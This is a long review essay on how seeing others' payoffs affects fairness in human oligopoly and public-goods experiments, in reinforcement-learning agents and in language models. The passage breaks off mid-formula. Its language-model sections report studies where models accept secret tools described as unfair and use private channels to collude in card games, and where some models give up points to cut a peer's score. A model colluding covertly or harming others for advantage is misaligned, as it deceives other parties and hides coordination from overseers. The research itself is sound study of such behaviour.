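Sellers in a market cannot agree in advance on how to divide profits, and seeing rivals' profits often makes them compete harder. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, put 120 people into Cournot markets of four identical sellers for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. Total output would be 49.5 at the joint-profit maximum, 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 at the competitive outcome, where price equals cost. The table gives average total output over the last 35 rounds.

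| What sellers saw after each round | What they knew about demand and costs | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| Own profit and rivals' total output | Everything | 84.3 |
| Also each rival's output and profit | Everything | 90.7 |
| Own profit only | Nothing | 102.1 |
| Also each rival's output and profit | A rough outline | 105.1 |
| Also each rival's output and profit | Nothing | 146.7 |

Among sellers who understood the market, showing them each rival's output and profit raised total output from 84.3 to 90.7. If a market produced these amounts in every round, its collusion index would be about −0.4 without the extra information and −0.9 with it. When sellers who knew nothing about demand or costs could see their rivals' results, they produced so much that they lost money in almost every round. Huck and colleagues suspected that some of these sellers had not understood the situation. In the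 published version, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) reach the same two conclusions: knowing more about the market reduces competition, and knowing more about rivals' outputs and profits increases it.

Imitation explains part of this increase. Of the 24 sellers with full information about the market and their rivals, 16 adjusted their output at least partly towards the most profitable response, and only six moved detectably towards the output of the highest earner. A minority of imitators may have been enough to push output up.

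In a second experiment, with 96 participants, the effect depended on whether a group's sellers chose quantities or prices. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly*, again used groups of four, but the goods were similar rather than identical. All sellers knew the demand and cost conditions and learned their rivals' average choice, and half also saw each rival's choice and profit. In the quantity markets, this extra information lowered the average price over the last 20 rounds from 76.3 to 52.2. In the price markets, the average was 45.2 without the extra information and 41.3 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

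Huck and colleagues suggest that sellers who set prices can see how copying the highest earner hurts them, because it usually means cutting their own price, which plainly reduces the profit on each unit. In markets where sellers choose quantities, the harm from expanding output is less visible. But a wish to earn more than rivals could explain sellers' behavior in those markets as well as imitation does.

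Both experiments revealed rivals' actions and profits at the same time, so neither shows which mattered. Since the sellers were identical, those who knew demand and costs could have calculated the profits from the actions. Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans separated the two in Cournot markets with three sellers. Citing a 1997 draft of that study, Huck and colleagues report that competition was slightly weaker when sellers saw each rival's output without its profit than when they saw both. Output was at or below the Nash level throughout. The published version, *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment* (2002), describes two rivals a seller might copy. Copying the one that earned the most leads towards competition, while copying the one whose output would be best for all sellers if everyone chose it leads towards collusion. Offerman and colleagues expected that showing profits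 would encourage the first kind of copying and showing only outputs would encourage the second, and their results largely agreed.

How prominently information is shown may affect competition, even when the information itself stays the same. Huck and colleagues describe a study by Bosch-Domènech and Vriend of markets with two or three sellers, all of whom could obtain the same facts. The evidence was somewhat mixed, but sellers tended to compete more when the presentation emphasised rivals' actions and profits over the structure of the market.

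The length of play matters as well as the number of sellers. Most laboratory markets last a few dozen rounds, but Friedman and colleagues let groups of two and three play for 1,200, showing them everyone's outputs and profits but not how the market worked. Within 50 rounds the price had fallen almost to cost. Output later dropped, and by the end pairs were close to full collusion and many groups of three were producing well below the Nash output.

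Prices have also risen outside the laboratory after firms became able to see more about each other. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged in one industry, to make the market more transparent. Prices then rose by 15 to 20 percent. The firms saw each other's prices, not profits, but prices are enough to reveal a secret discount.

### Public goods and the case against social preferences

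In the public-goods experiment by Nikiforakis described in the first section, groups that saw a list of payoffs contributed less and earned less than groups that saw the equivalent list of contributions. Nikiforakis suggests that the display affects the standard a group settles on for how much to contribute. A list of contributions makes it obvious who gave the most, while a list of payoffs puts the free rider at the top.

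*Prosocial Preferences Do Not Explain Human Cooperation in Public-Goods Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2013) reaches the more radical conclusion stated in its title, based on a related experiment. Some participants played the usual game. Others, who did not know that other people were involved, put money into what they believed was a "black box" that returned an amount according to a formula. They contributed about as much as those playing the usual game. A third group was also told how contributions affected the other players' earnings, and it contributed less. When the experimenters changed the returns so that giving everything was the most profitable choice, people still held some money back.

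Burton-Chellew and West argue that much apparent generosity is imperfect play. In their account, called payoff learning, people who do not know what pays best try intermediate contributions and adjust them as they see the results. This predicts that contributions will start well above zero and fall as people discover that giving less earns more, which is what usually happens in the standard game. But a model of social preferences can produce the same decline if people who are willing to cooperate grow disappointed with free riders.

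Those who defend social preferences cite experiments that leave less room for learning. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked participants how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half said they would give more if others gave more, although giving nothing always paid best, and about 30 percent said they would give nothing regardless. In *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) responded by having people play with computers that could not benefit from a contribution. Many still matched the computers' contributions. Concern for the other players cannot explain this, so it considerably weakens the evidence from public-goods games.

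Confusion about the game may explain some contributions, but that does not rule out social preferences in general. In the ultimatum game, a responder offered 20 cents out of a dollar simply chooses between 20 cents and nothing, so confusion is an unlikely reason to reject the offer. Rejections are therefore stronger evidence that people will give up money to avoid an unfair result than contributing half of one's money is evidence of wanting to help the group.

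The effect of showing people each other's earnings varied across these games. Seeing earnings moved bargainers towards equal amounts of money when the poorer one could see the gap, increased competition among four sellers choosing quantities, and reduced contributions to a common account. Other information often mattered as much as the earnings. Bargainers ignored unequal prizes when the prizes were in chips of unknown value, and sellers who saw each other's outputs but not profits competed slightly less than those who saw both.

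## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning become fair by themselves?

People come to an experiment with habits of sharing and expectations about how others will behave. A reinforcement-learning agent starts with neither, and training changes its behavior only in ways that tend to raise its reward. When agents are rewarded only for their own payoffs, they typically fail to cooperate in social dilemmas. They have learned to share, or to punish agents who are ahead, mainly when designers included other agents' payoffs in the reward.

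### Selfish learners in social dilemmas

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of independent learners, which each learn from their own observations and rewards, in the game Coins. Each agent has a color, and coins of both colors appear on a grid. An agent gains 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2. A selfish learner has no reason to avoid the other agent's coins, because only the other agent is penalized. If both take every coin they reach, on average half the coins each collects are the other's color, so each gains 1 per coin it collects and loses an average of 1 per coin the other collects.

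Demir and colleagues used a version of the coin game in which coins are worth more to one agent than to the other, with penalties scaled to match. The selfish learners took both colors, and their average return settled at about zero. Both agents did equally badly, so their equal payoffs are not a sign of fairness. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) likewise treats fairness as a matter of how agents divide their returns, not how large the total is.

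Hughes and colleagues used two larger games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which five agents move around a grid collecting apples that each give a reward of 1. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself and can fine another agent 50 by giving up 1 of its own reward.

In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clear waste from a river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain. An empty spot has a 5 percent chance per step of producing an apple if at least three apples are nearby, 0.5 percent if there is one, and no chance if there are none. If agents pick every apple in a patch, none grow back for the rest of the episode. Selfish agents failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game.

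Hughes and colleagues also tested generosity directly. Two players collected apples in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, the button sent the presser's remaining apples to the other player. In another, it created apples for the poorer player without taking any from the richer one. In a third, it let the poorer player remove the richer player's apples. Selfish agents did not press the button in any of the games, even when they could give without losing anything.

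### Envy and guilt as parts of the reward

To change this, Hughes and colleagues replaced each agent's payoff r with a subjective reward u:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here N is the number of agents. This is the Fehr-Schmidt formula applied to the running totals, e, described in the first section. If the formula compared payoffs from single steps, an agent would seem to be ahead whenever it ate an apple a moment before the others.

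Suppose an agent with α = 5 trails one player by 10 and is level with the other three. It loses 5/4 × 10, or 12.5, at every step. If it gives up 1 to fine the leader, it falls 1 behind the other three, but its loss drops to 3.75 per step. The envy term therefore gives an agent a reason to punish.

The strongest results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. These weights are on a different scale from the human averages of about 0.4 and 0.3, because an agent is penalized for the same gap again at each step. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used running totals that keep 97.5 percent of their value from one step to the next, so one apple adds 40 to the sum of an agent's totals over time. At that rate, an agent that is already ahead of everyone would eventually lose 0.05 × 40, or 2, for eating one more apple.

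Guilt and envy helped in different games.

| Game | Agents with guilt | Agents with envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | In groups of five, two agents cleaned consistently and the group earned a large total | No improvement |
| Harvest | A small improvement when all five had guilt | A much larger improvement, even with one envious agent in five, but heavy losses to fines |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty fastest by cleaning, which produces apples for others. Envy increases the appeal of fining but not of cleaning. In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples alone, and guilt is only a noisy signal of when to do so. Fines work better there because an agent is fined just as it overeats.

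A simple calculation by Hughes and colleagues helps explain why guilt deters defection only when enough other agents cooperate. Suppose that in the short run defecting earns d and cooperating earns a smaller amount, c. If a share x of a large group cooperates, a defector earns x(d − c) more than the average. If guilt reduces its reward by β times that lead, defecting is worse than cooperating only when βx is greater than 1. With β = 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating. According to Hughes and colleagues, early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup but defectors in Harvest.

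The added penalties for being ahead or behind also made learning easier, and the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed them. Selfish agents struggle to connect eating an apple now with a bare field hundreds of steps later, and the penalties give them immediate feedback. Some of the improvement may therefore come from earlier feedback, which a designer could also provide without comparing payoffs.

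### Fairness from rejection and from selection

In *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) argued that agents working with people may miss their goals if they ignore fairness. They treated fairness as something to design, and tested this in the ultimatum game with a simple learner. The first agent keeps a bell curve of possible demands. In each round it tries the center of the curve and one random draw, then shifts the curve towards whichever did better. It never receives the other agent's payoff, only a Fehr-Schmidt utility that the software calculates from both payoffs.

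The two agents divided 100, starting from an equal split, with α = 0.6 in every case.

| β | Can the second agent reject? | Average split after learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 50 to 50 |
| 0.3 | No | 100 to 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 72 to 28 |

Guilt of 0.3 is too weak to make the first agent share voluntarily. The agent left 28 because the second agent rejected anything below about 27. A completely selfish agent would have the same reason to share, so selfish learners can make fairer offers when others can refuse bad ones. But De Jong and colleagues fixed the second agent's rule in advance, so it did not learn to refuse in this experiment.

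Wang and colleagues wanted agents to acquire social motives without a hand-written formula. Each agent's reward was its own payoff plus the output of a small neural network, the reward network, which took all players' recent or expected payoffs as input. Agents learned how to act in the games, while an evolutionary process copied and altered the more successful reward networks over a longer period.

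Whether agents become fair depends on what counts as success. If agents meet at random and evolution favors those with the highest individual payoffs, evolutionary theory predicts no altruism, because selfish agents exploit generous ones. Wang and colleagues therefore tried matching cooperative agents with each other. In another version, all five players in a game shared one reward network, which was selected for the group's total payoff. They report that the shared version solved both Cleanup and Harvest. The agents' motives evolved, but the designers had chosen a selection test that favored motives that were good for the group.

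*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2026) goes back to specifying agents' motives by hand. Its agents gain reward both when others do better and when payoffs are more equal. They use expected future payoffs so that they can act before payoffs become unequal.

### Fair-PPO and gaps between groups

A designer can also penalise inequality without having the agents compare themselves with anyone. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, modified PPO, a standard training algorithm that limits how much each update can change an agent's behavior. Their version, Fair-PPO, works with two groups that differ in some attribute, such as how fast their members can move. It proceeds in four steps:

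1. The agents play an episode.
2. A central program calculates the gap between the two groups' average total rewards.
3. It calculates a second gap, between the average future rewards that the groups' value networks predict.
4. Training subtracts a weighted sum of the two gaps from the objective that each agent learns to maximise.

The first gap corrects for past inequality, and the second accounts for further inequality that is expected. Neither measures inequality between individuals. For example, if two slow agents earn 0 and 20 and two fast agents earn 10 each, the first gap is zero even though one slow agent earns nothing.

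La Malfa and colleagues tested Fair-PPO in a berry-collecting game where half of each team could move only every other turn. In the policies with smaller gaps, agents spent more time ripening bushes, which helped others, and less time eating. In a simulated hospital, they compared the rewards of patients with and without impaired mobility, not those of the agents that managed the hospital. The setting with the smallest gap reduced it from 6.83 under ordinary PPO to 5.31, but patients treated per day fell from 106 to 69. The size of that drop is uncertain, since in a second comparison in the same paper, only 64 patients per day were treated under ordinary PPO.

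### Unequal agents and hidden rewards

Hughes and colleagues' formula treats any gap in rewards as unfair, which causes problems when agents differ. Demir and colleagues ran Harvest with ten agents, half earning 1.5 per apple and half earning 0.5. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners received such large envy penalties that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under another fairness method, which set a target for the ratio of others' rewards to an agent's own, low earners used a beam to remove high earners from the game temporarily because this narrowed the gap.

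Demir and colleagues made three changes, the first of which was to measure each agent's success against its own range. They illustrate why with two prisoners, the second of whom always serves five extra years because of an earlier conviction. If both cooperate, they serve 1 and 6 years. If the second betrays the first, they serve 3 and 5, so the betrayer still looks worse off. On a scale from each prisoner's worst outcome (0) to their best (1), mutual cooperation gives both 0.67, while the betrayal gives the victim 0 and the betrayer 1. In the games, each agent's scale runs from its lowest to its highest running total so far.

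The second change gives larger envy and guilt weights to agents whose actions affect the environment more. Designers choose these weights by hand.

The third change limits what agents need to know. Each agent keeps an estimate of every other agent's scaled total and records when it was last updated. It copies the current total of any agent in view, and for an agent out of view, it takes the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see. With all three changes, both high and low earners in Harvest cooperated, and low earners no longer singled out high earners for removal. The method replaces global visibility of payoffs with local visibility. Demir and colleagues say that it needs no direct access to other agents' internal information, but an agent still reads the payoff totals of its visible neighbors and passes them on.

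*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, 2026) removes access to others' rewards. Each agent learns a model of what earns it reward, watches what happens to the others, and estimates how much it would have earned in their place. It then applies a standard social preference to those estimates, either by changing its reward or by changing how strongly it learns from each experience. Agents learned to cooperate in all three test environments, including in settings where independent learners failed. They often divided their joint returns more equally than agents that saw the true rewards.

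This method depends on the agents having similar interests. In the unequal version of Harvest, an agent that earns 1.5 per apple would credit a neighbor with 1.5 for an apple that brings the neighbor only 0.5. It would then try to equalise the number of apples, not the rewards. That may be a reasonable kind of fairness, but it could fail if the agents wanted different things.

### Can selfish agents exploit fair ones?

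Guilt worked only when nearly every agent had it, and Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable." A selfish agent placed among guilty ones in Cleanup can eat apples while they clean, and guilt gives them no way to stop it.

One response is to make agents envious, since a single envious agent could protect the apples in Harvest. But its fines wasted much of what the group earned, and punishing also reduces the punisher's own earnings, a loss that other cooperators avoid. De Jong and colleagues review evolutionary models in which cooperators who never punish gradually replace those who do, and free riders then return. In some models, punishers last if agents may also decline to take part. Designers can keep punishers from disappearing by fixing an agent's envy weight, but the problem may return if each agent has a different owner who can lower the weight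 so that the agent loses less by fining others.

Matching cooperators with each other, as Wang and colleagues did, also protects them. This requires a reliable sign of who cooperates, which agents in these games do not normally have. In the experiment, the software identified cooperators by how often each agent cleaned or how far its payoff fell below the group's average.

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, raise the related objection that inequity aversion compares only payoffs, so it treats a free rider and a contributor alike if their payoffs are equal. Their agents estimate how different the environment would look if another agent had been absent, and multiply that agent's payoff by the resulting impact score before comparing payoffs. In their experiments, this raised total rewards over ordinary inequity aversion by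 54 percent in Cleanup and 39 percent in Harvest.

However, the correction does not punish free riders. Suppose every agent's total is 10 and the free rider's impact score is 0.2. Another agent then counts the free rider's total as 2, calculates that it is 8 ahead, and receives a guilt penalty. Its guilt penalty is larger towards the free rider than towards a contributor, and its envy penalty is smaller. The higher totals show that agents cooperate better when they all use this rule, but they don't show that the rule would protect them from a selfish newcomer.

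### Inferring concern for others from behavior

Designers who write an agent's reward know how much weight it gives to others. For an agent of unknown origin, an observer has to infer a reward that would explain its behavior, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) assumes that each agent maximizes its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others. An agent is selfish if λ is 0, generous if it is positive, and hostile if it is negative.

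Their most accurate method first uses recorded play to estimate how likely each agent is to choose each action in each situation. Then, for many combinations of private rewards and λ, it calculates how an agent with those values would respond to the other agents. It gives more weight to combinations whose predictions match the recorded behavior.

Observing only one pair of agents leaves too many possible explanations for their behavior. In a cooking game where players earn a point for each soup they deliver, a cook that leaves deliveries to its partner may want the partner to earn points, or may value some other task. The observer can discard any explanation that fits the cook's behavior with one partner but not with another. Villin and Dimitrakakis created three cooks with λ values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the estimates of λ approached the true values as the number of recordings grew. With only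 two cooks, the estimates were worse than random guesses, even with many recordings.

These cooks were artificial agents that behaved much as the method assumes. Real agents may fit its assumptions less well, and a single λ cannot represent someone who envies richer players but feels guilty towards poorer ones. The model also assumes that an agent's choices depend only on the current situation. In the earlier two-seller market, selfish sellers who limit production because they fear retaliation can produce the same amounts as sellers with a λ of 1. The method could therefore wrongly classify selfish sellers as generous unless its description of the situation included past play.

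### Visible rewards with a selfish goal

To test directly whether seeing others' payoffs makes agents fairer, researchers would train two groups of agents on the same selfish reward and let only one group see what its fellow agents earn. No such experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published, though one may exist. Hughes and colleagues do not make clear whether their selfish agents saw the running totals, so we cannot answer the question from their results.

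Seeing other agents' outcomes does not change a selfish agent's reward, so there is little reason to expect it to produce fairness, but it could still change behavior. In Harvest, a display of totals would show which agents had been eating fastest, and a selfish agent might learn to avoid or fine them if that left more apples for itself. An experimenter could distinguish such tactics from concern for others by then putting the trained agents into the button game in which giving does not reduce the giver's own reward and the other player cannot respond. Agents that had learned only tactics would have no reason to press the button.

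## Do language models show envy, guilt or a preference for equal shares?

Designers can set the weights on envy (α) and guilt (β) in a reinforcement-learning agent's reward. Nobody sets these weights for a language model, so researchers have to estimate them from its choices, usually in two games that economists devised to study people.

One is the ultimatum game described earlier, and the other is the dictator game, which is the same except that the second player cannot reject the division. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these games to a model in a few lines of text. In the ultimatum game, a proposer must offer another player a whole number of dollars out of $100, and a responder must name the smallest offer it would accept. The prompt makes clear what both players would earn from each choice, but gives no other information about the other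 player.

### Estimating α and β from offers and refusals

As with people, the lowest offer a model accepts gives an estimate of its envy, α. A model that accepts $30 but nothing lower ends up $40 behind the proposer. Accepting is worth 30 − 40α to it, which must be close to zero, so α is about 30/40, or 0.75.

A dictator's gift is a less precise measure of guilt, since it shows only whether β is above 1/2, the level at which sharing becomes worthwhile. One version of the game in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism* multiplies each dollar given by four, so each dollar narrows the gap between the players by $5. A dictator with β above 0.2 would then give $20, leaving each player with $80. A dictator that wanted the largest total would give all $100, leaving the other player with $400, so this version can separate guilt from a wish to raise the total.

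Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated both weights for Gemma-7B, Google's small open model from 2024. Gemma divided stakes of 2 to 10 units, with 100 repetitions of each set-up. They calculated an envy weight (α) of about 0.454 from the lowest offer that Gemma accepted more than half the time, and a guilt weight (β) of about 0.542 from its average offer. They concluded that Gemma reversed the usual human pattern, in which envy is stronger than guilt.

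Both figures are uncertain. Corazzini and colleagues also report that Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. A responder that accepts 1 unit out of 10 ends up 8 units behind the proposer, so its α can be at most 0.125. With an α of 0.454, it would reject any offer below about 2.4 units. But accepting 1 unit out of 4 allows an α of up to 0.5, so the estimate depends heavily on which stakes it includes.

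The estimate of guilt has a different weakness. When Corazzini and colleagues gave the players male or female identities, Gemma's average offers were between 46 and 48 percent, but a selfish proposer might offer as much if it expected low offers to be rejected. A dictator game would have removed that motive, because the recipient can't reject the offer.

The minimum offer a responder accepts can also change with the prompt. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Qwen3, a 2025 model, rejected more unfair offers after prompts designed to induce sadness or disgust. An α measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another. This does not rule out a concern for fairness, since people show a similar effect.

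### Paying to stay ahead

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested whether models would give up points because of what another model received. Their eight models all date from 2024 or 2025. The prompt described a 100-point evaluation and offered four options, each with points for the model and for a peer. There were three versions of the options:

| Option | Version 1: own points, peer's points | Version 2 | Version 3 |
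|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 9 |
| B | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| C | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −2 |
| D | −3, −5 | −1, −6 | −3, −4 |

Option A gives both players the most points in every version, so a selfish model and a generous one would both choose it. Its only drawback is that the peer gets more than the model. Option B gives the model 1 point less than A but puts it ahead of the peer. In version 1, a player with Fehr-Schmidt preferences chooses B only if its α exceeds its β by more than 1/2. Options C and D in that version give the model even fewer points without increasing its lead, so they appeal only to a player that wants the peer to have less.

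In version 2, a model goes from 2 behind at A to 5 ahead at D as its own earnings fall, although Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe it as a version in which earning more also widens the lead. Version 2 is therefore the most direct test of how much of its own earnings a model will give up for a lead.

Each conversation had three turns:

1. The model chose an option without knowing who was ahead.
2. It learned that it was leading or lagging, by a little or a lot, and could change its choice.
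3. It learned which option the peer had chosen and the resulting points, and could change again.

The researchers supplied the peer's choice rather than using a live response. They combined each of the four possible choices with each of the four status messages, which gave 896 conversations for each version across 56 ordered pairings of models. The models could see both players' payoffs for every option from the start, and their standing from the second turn.

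| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Moved to options that cost the peer heavily, even at its own expense |
| Qwen3-30B | In one transcript, gave up 4 points to reduce the peer's score after a hostile move |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 | Chose B at every turn in version 1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Chose B and cited fairness and mutual benefit |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Switched options to balance their own points against their standing |
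| Grok-3-mini | Mostly put its own points first |

Llama showed the clearest willingness to reduce a peer's payoff. Claude and DeepSeek gave up one point to be ahead. The evidence on Mistral is confusing. Ramamoorthy and colleagues read its choice of B as cooperation, but treat the same choice by Claude and DeepSeek as competition hidden behind ethical language. They also report that Mistral had the lowest envy scores, although a model that always chose B would have the same scores as Claude.

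In version 1, B is no fairer than A because the gap is 2 points either way, and B gives the peer 5 fewer points. GPT-5-mini's explanation for choosing B in that version was more straightforward, namely that A would leave it with fewer points than the peer.

These choices may reflect an attempt to win rather than envy. A model told about an evaluation, a competitor and its own standing could reasonably treat rank as important. Comparing choices after the status message "lagging significantly" with choices after a small deficit would help to separate the two motives. That message meant that no available option could close the gap, so envy could still explain sacrificing points, but an attempt to win could not.

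Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave models envy questionnaires adapted from ones for people. Average ratings for distress at being outperformed ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 on a seven-point scale, but hostile answers were less common when the questions described a workplace. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave some of the most hostile answers on one questionnaire and the most modest descriptions of itself on another. These answers are weaker evidence than choices in which a model gives up points, because a model can describe resentment without acting on it.

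### Accepting an unfair advantage

A model with enough guilt should turn down an advantage that harms others. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models two optional tools for use with one partner: a private message channel and a source of strategic hints. The basic offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and the models could refuse without penalty. The tool became active only if the chosen partner also agreed.

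The offers came in two four-player games. One was Liar's Bar, a card game in which players bluff about their cards and challenge one another's claims. The other was a text version of Cleanup, the game of apples and river pollution from the previous section. The tools gave the pair private messages or hints but didn't show them anyone's payoff.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the message channel and the hints, at least 98 percent of the time. The table shows the acceptance rates for the two tools, in that order, for six of the twelve models.

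| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral description | Ethical concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100%, 98% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 3%, 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |

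Zeng and Rudzicz examined 40 explanations that GPT-4.1 gave for accepting a tool and 40 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave for refusing one. Both models often acknowledged that the tool was unfair, but GPT-4.1 accepted every offer and Claude accepted none. GPT-4.1 cited the strategic benefit, while Claude cited fairness.

GPT-4.1's decision also depended on the goal it was given. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, its acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 percent. In a separate sample of 20 offers without that instruction, it refused 18, and all 18 explanations mentioned fairness. But it still accepted the message channel every time. The eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, gave the same answers with or without the instruction.

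The neutral description kept the tool private and exclusive, but left out the adversarial language and the statement that it was unfair. Both models that had refused the tool often accepted it under this description. A model that cared only about payoffs should have made the same choice under either description, provided it understood that the tool could harm others. The two models may not have understood this, in which case the label gave them information as well as a moral cue. When only the word "unfair" was removed, however, Claude still refused both tools.

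Refusal can also have little to do with fairness. Claude refused tools even when they were available to everyone on equal terms, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted them.

The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, but Zeng and Rudzicz found the same dependence on wording in four newer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, for example, refused the explicitly unfair offer but accepted the neutral one.

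Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games only with four small open-weight models. In Liar's Bar, pairs with the message channel used it to share their cards and promise not to challenge each other. Their challenge rate fell from 97.6 to 30.7 percent, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. Equality, measured as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, fell from 0.74 without a tool to 0.60 with the channel in Liar's Bar, and from 0.94 to 0.67 in Cleanup. The models showed little sign of guilt about this inequality, even though they had been told the tool was unfair.

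### When the other player has the same name

If a model chooses based on payoffs, changing only the other player's name should make little difference. Long and Teplica (2025) tested this in *The AI in the Mirror* with GPT-4o from 2024 and three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3). Two players each received 10 points per round and decided how many to put into a common pool. Each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player, so a selfish player would keep all 10, even though each player would earn 16 if both contributed everything and only 10 if neither contributed.

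Each game lasted 20 rounds. After every round, a model saw the total contribution, its own gain and its accumulated points. In two-player games, it could therefore calculate what the other player had contributed and earned. Some prompts called the opponent "another AI agent." Others gave the opponent the model's own name, which was false in the two-player games. The models were also instructed to favor the common good, to favor themselves, or to do neither.

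The table shows how much the average contribution changed when a model was told it was playing itself. In each case, both players had the same type of instruction.

| Model | Common good, first version | Common good, revised version | Selfish, first version | Selfish, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
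| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first version, models instructed to be selfish contributed more when they were told they were playing themselves. A selfish model might do this if it predicted that a copy would make the same choice. This does not explain why models instructed to favor the common good contributed less.

Most of these effects shrank in the revised version, and some reversed. Long and Teplica had reworded the prompt, stopped asking for reasons before each choice, and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round. They made these changes partly because Claude's responses had mentioned the repeated reminders, with a count as high as seven in one game. They made all three changes at once, so the results do not show which one mattered.

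The next games used four real copies of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to favor the common good, contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told that the others were copies, whereas in the first two-player version it had contributed less. The effect may have reversed because players could no longer work out each individual's contribution from the total, or because the group was larger.

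### Defection in one-shot dilemmas

Newer models seem to cooperate less when a game has only one round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and five newer set-ups, all using models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas, and each was told every player's possible payoffs but not what the others would choose.

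The five newer set-ups nearly always defected, choosing the action that was better for themselves and worse for the group. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20 percent of the time in the fourth, a public-goods game. The newer models defected with or without reasoning, although earlier work had linked defection to reasoning models.

This does not prove that they lacked guilt. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A player that defects against a cooperator earns 3, and the cooperator earns nothing. A player with Fehr-Schmidt preferences that is certain the other will cooperate will also cooperate if β is at least 1/3, because defecting is then worth 3 − 3β, which is at most 2. But it will defect if it expects the other to defect. Even a player with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.6 would cooperate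 only if it thought the other was at least 76 percent likely to cooperate.

A more serious limitation is that Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, so models that defected were following their instructions. A second language model sorted the players' stated reasons into 15 categories, and almost none fell under inequity aversion. This shows that the models did not bring in fairness against their instructions, but it does not show how they would have behaved without those instructions.

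The same models cooperated much more when it was in their own interest. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 0.07 in a single round. It was 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly and could see one another's actions from the last three rounds, and 0.80 when players could agree to binding payments that depended on their actions. The most common reasons for cooperating were self-interest and strategy, so cooperation could rise a lot without any change in how much the models cared about others.

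### Do the estimates carry over?

A stable preference should help predict choices in more than one game. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this with three open-weight models from 2026: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They first gave the models 15 sets of simple choices, many of them about dividing money as in a dictator game. The models then played three social dilemmas with a partner that followed a fixed rule. The prompt disclosed the partner's rule and the rules of the game, and the model kept the history of play between rounds.

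They described each model's preferences with this formula:

U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − e × |own payoff − partner's payoff| + v × environmental benefit

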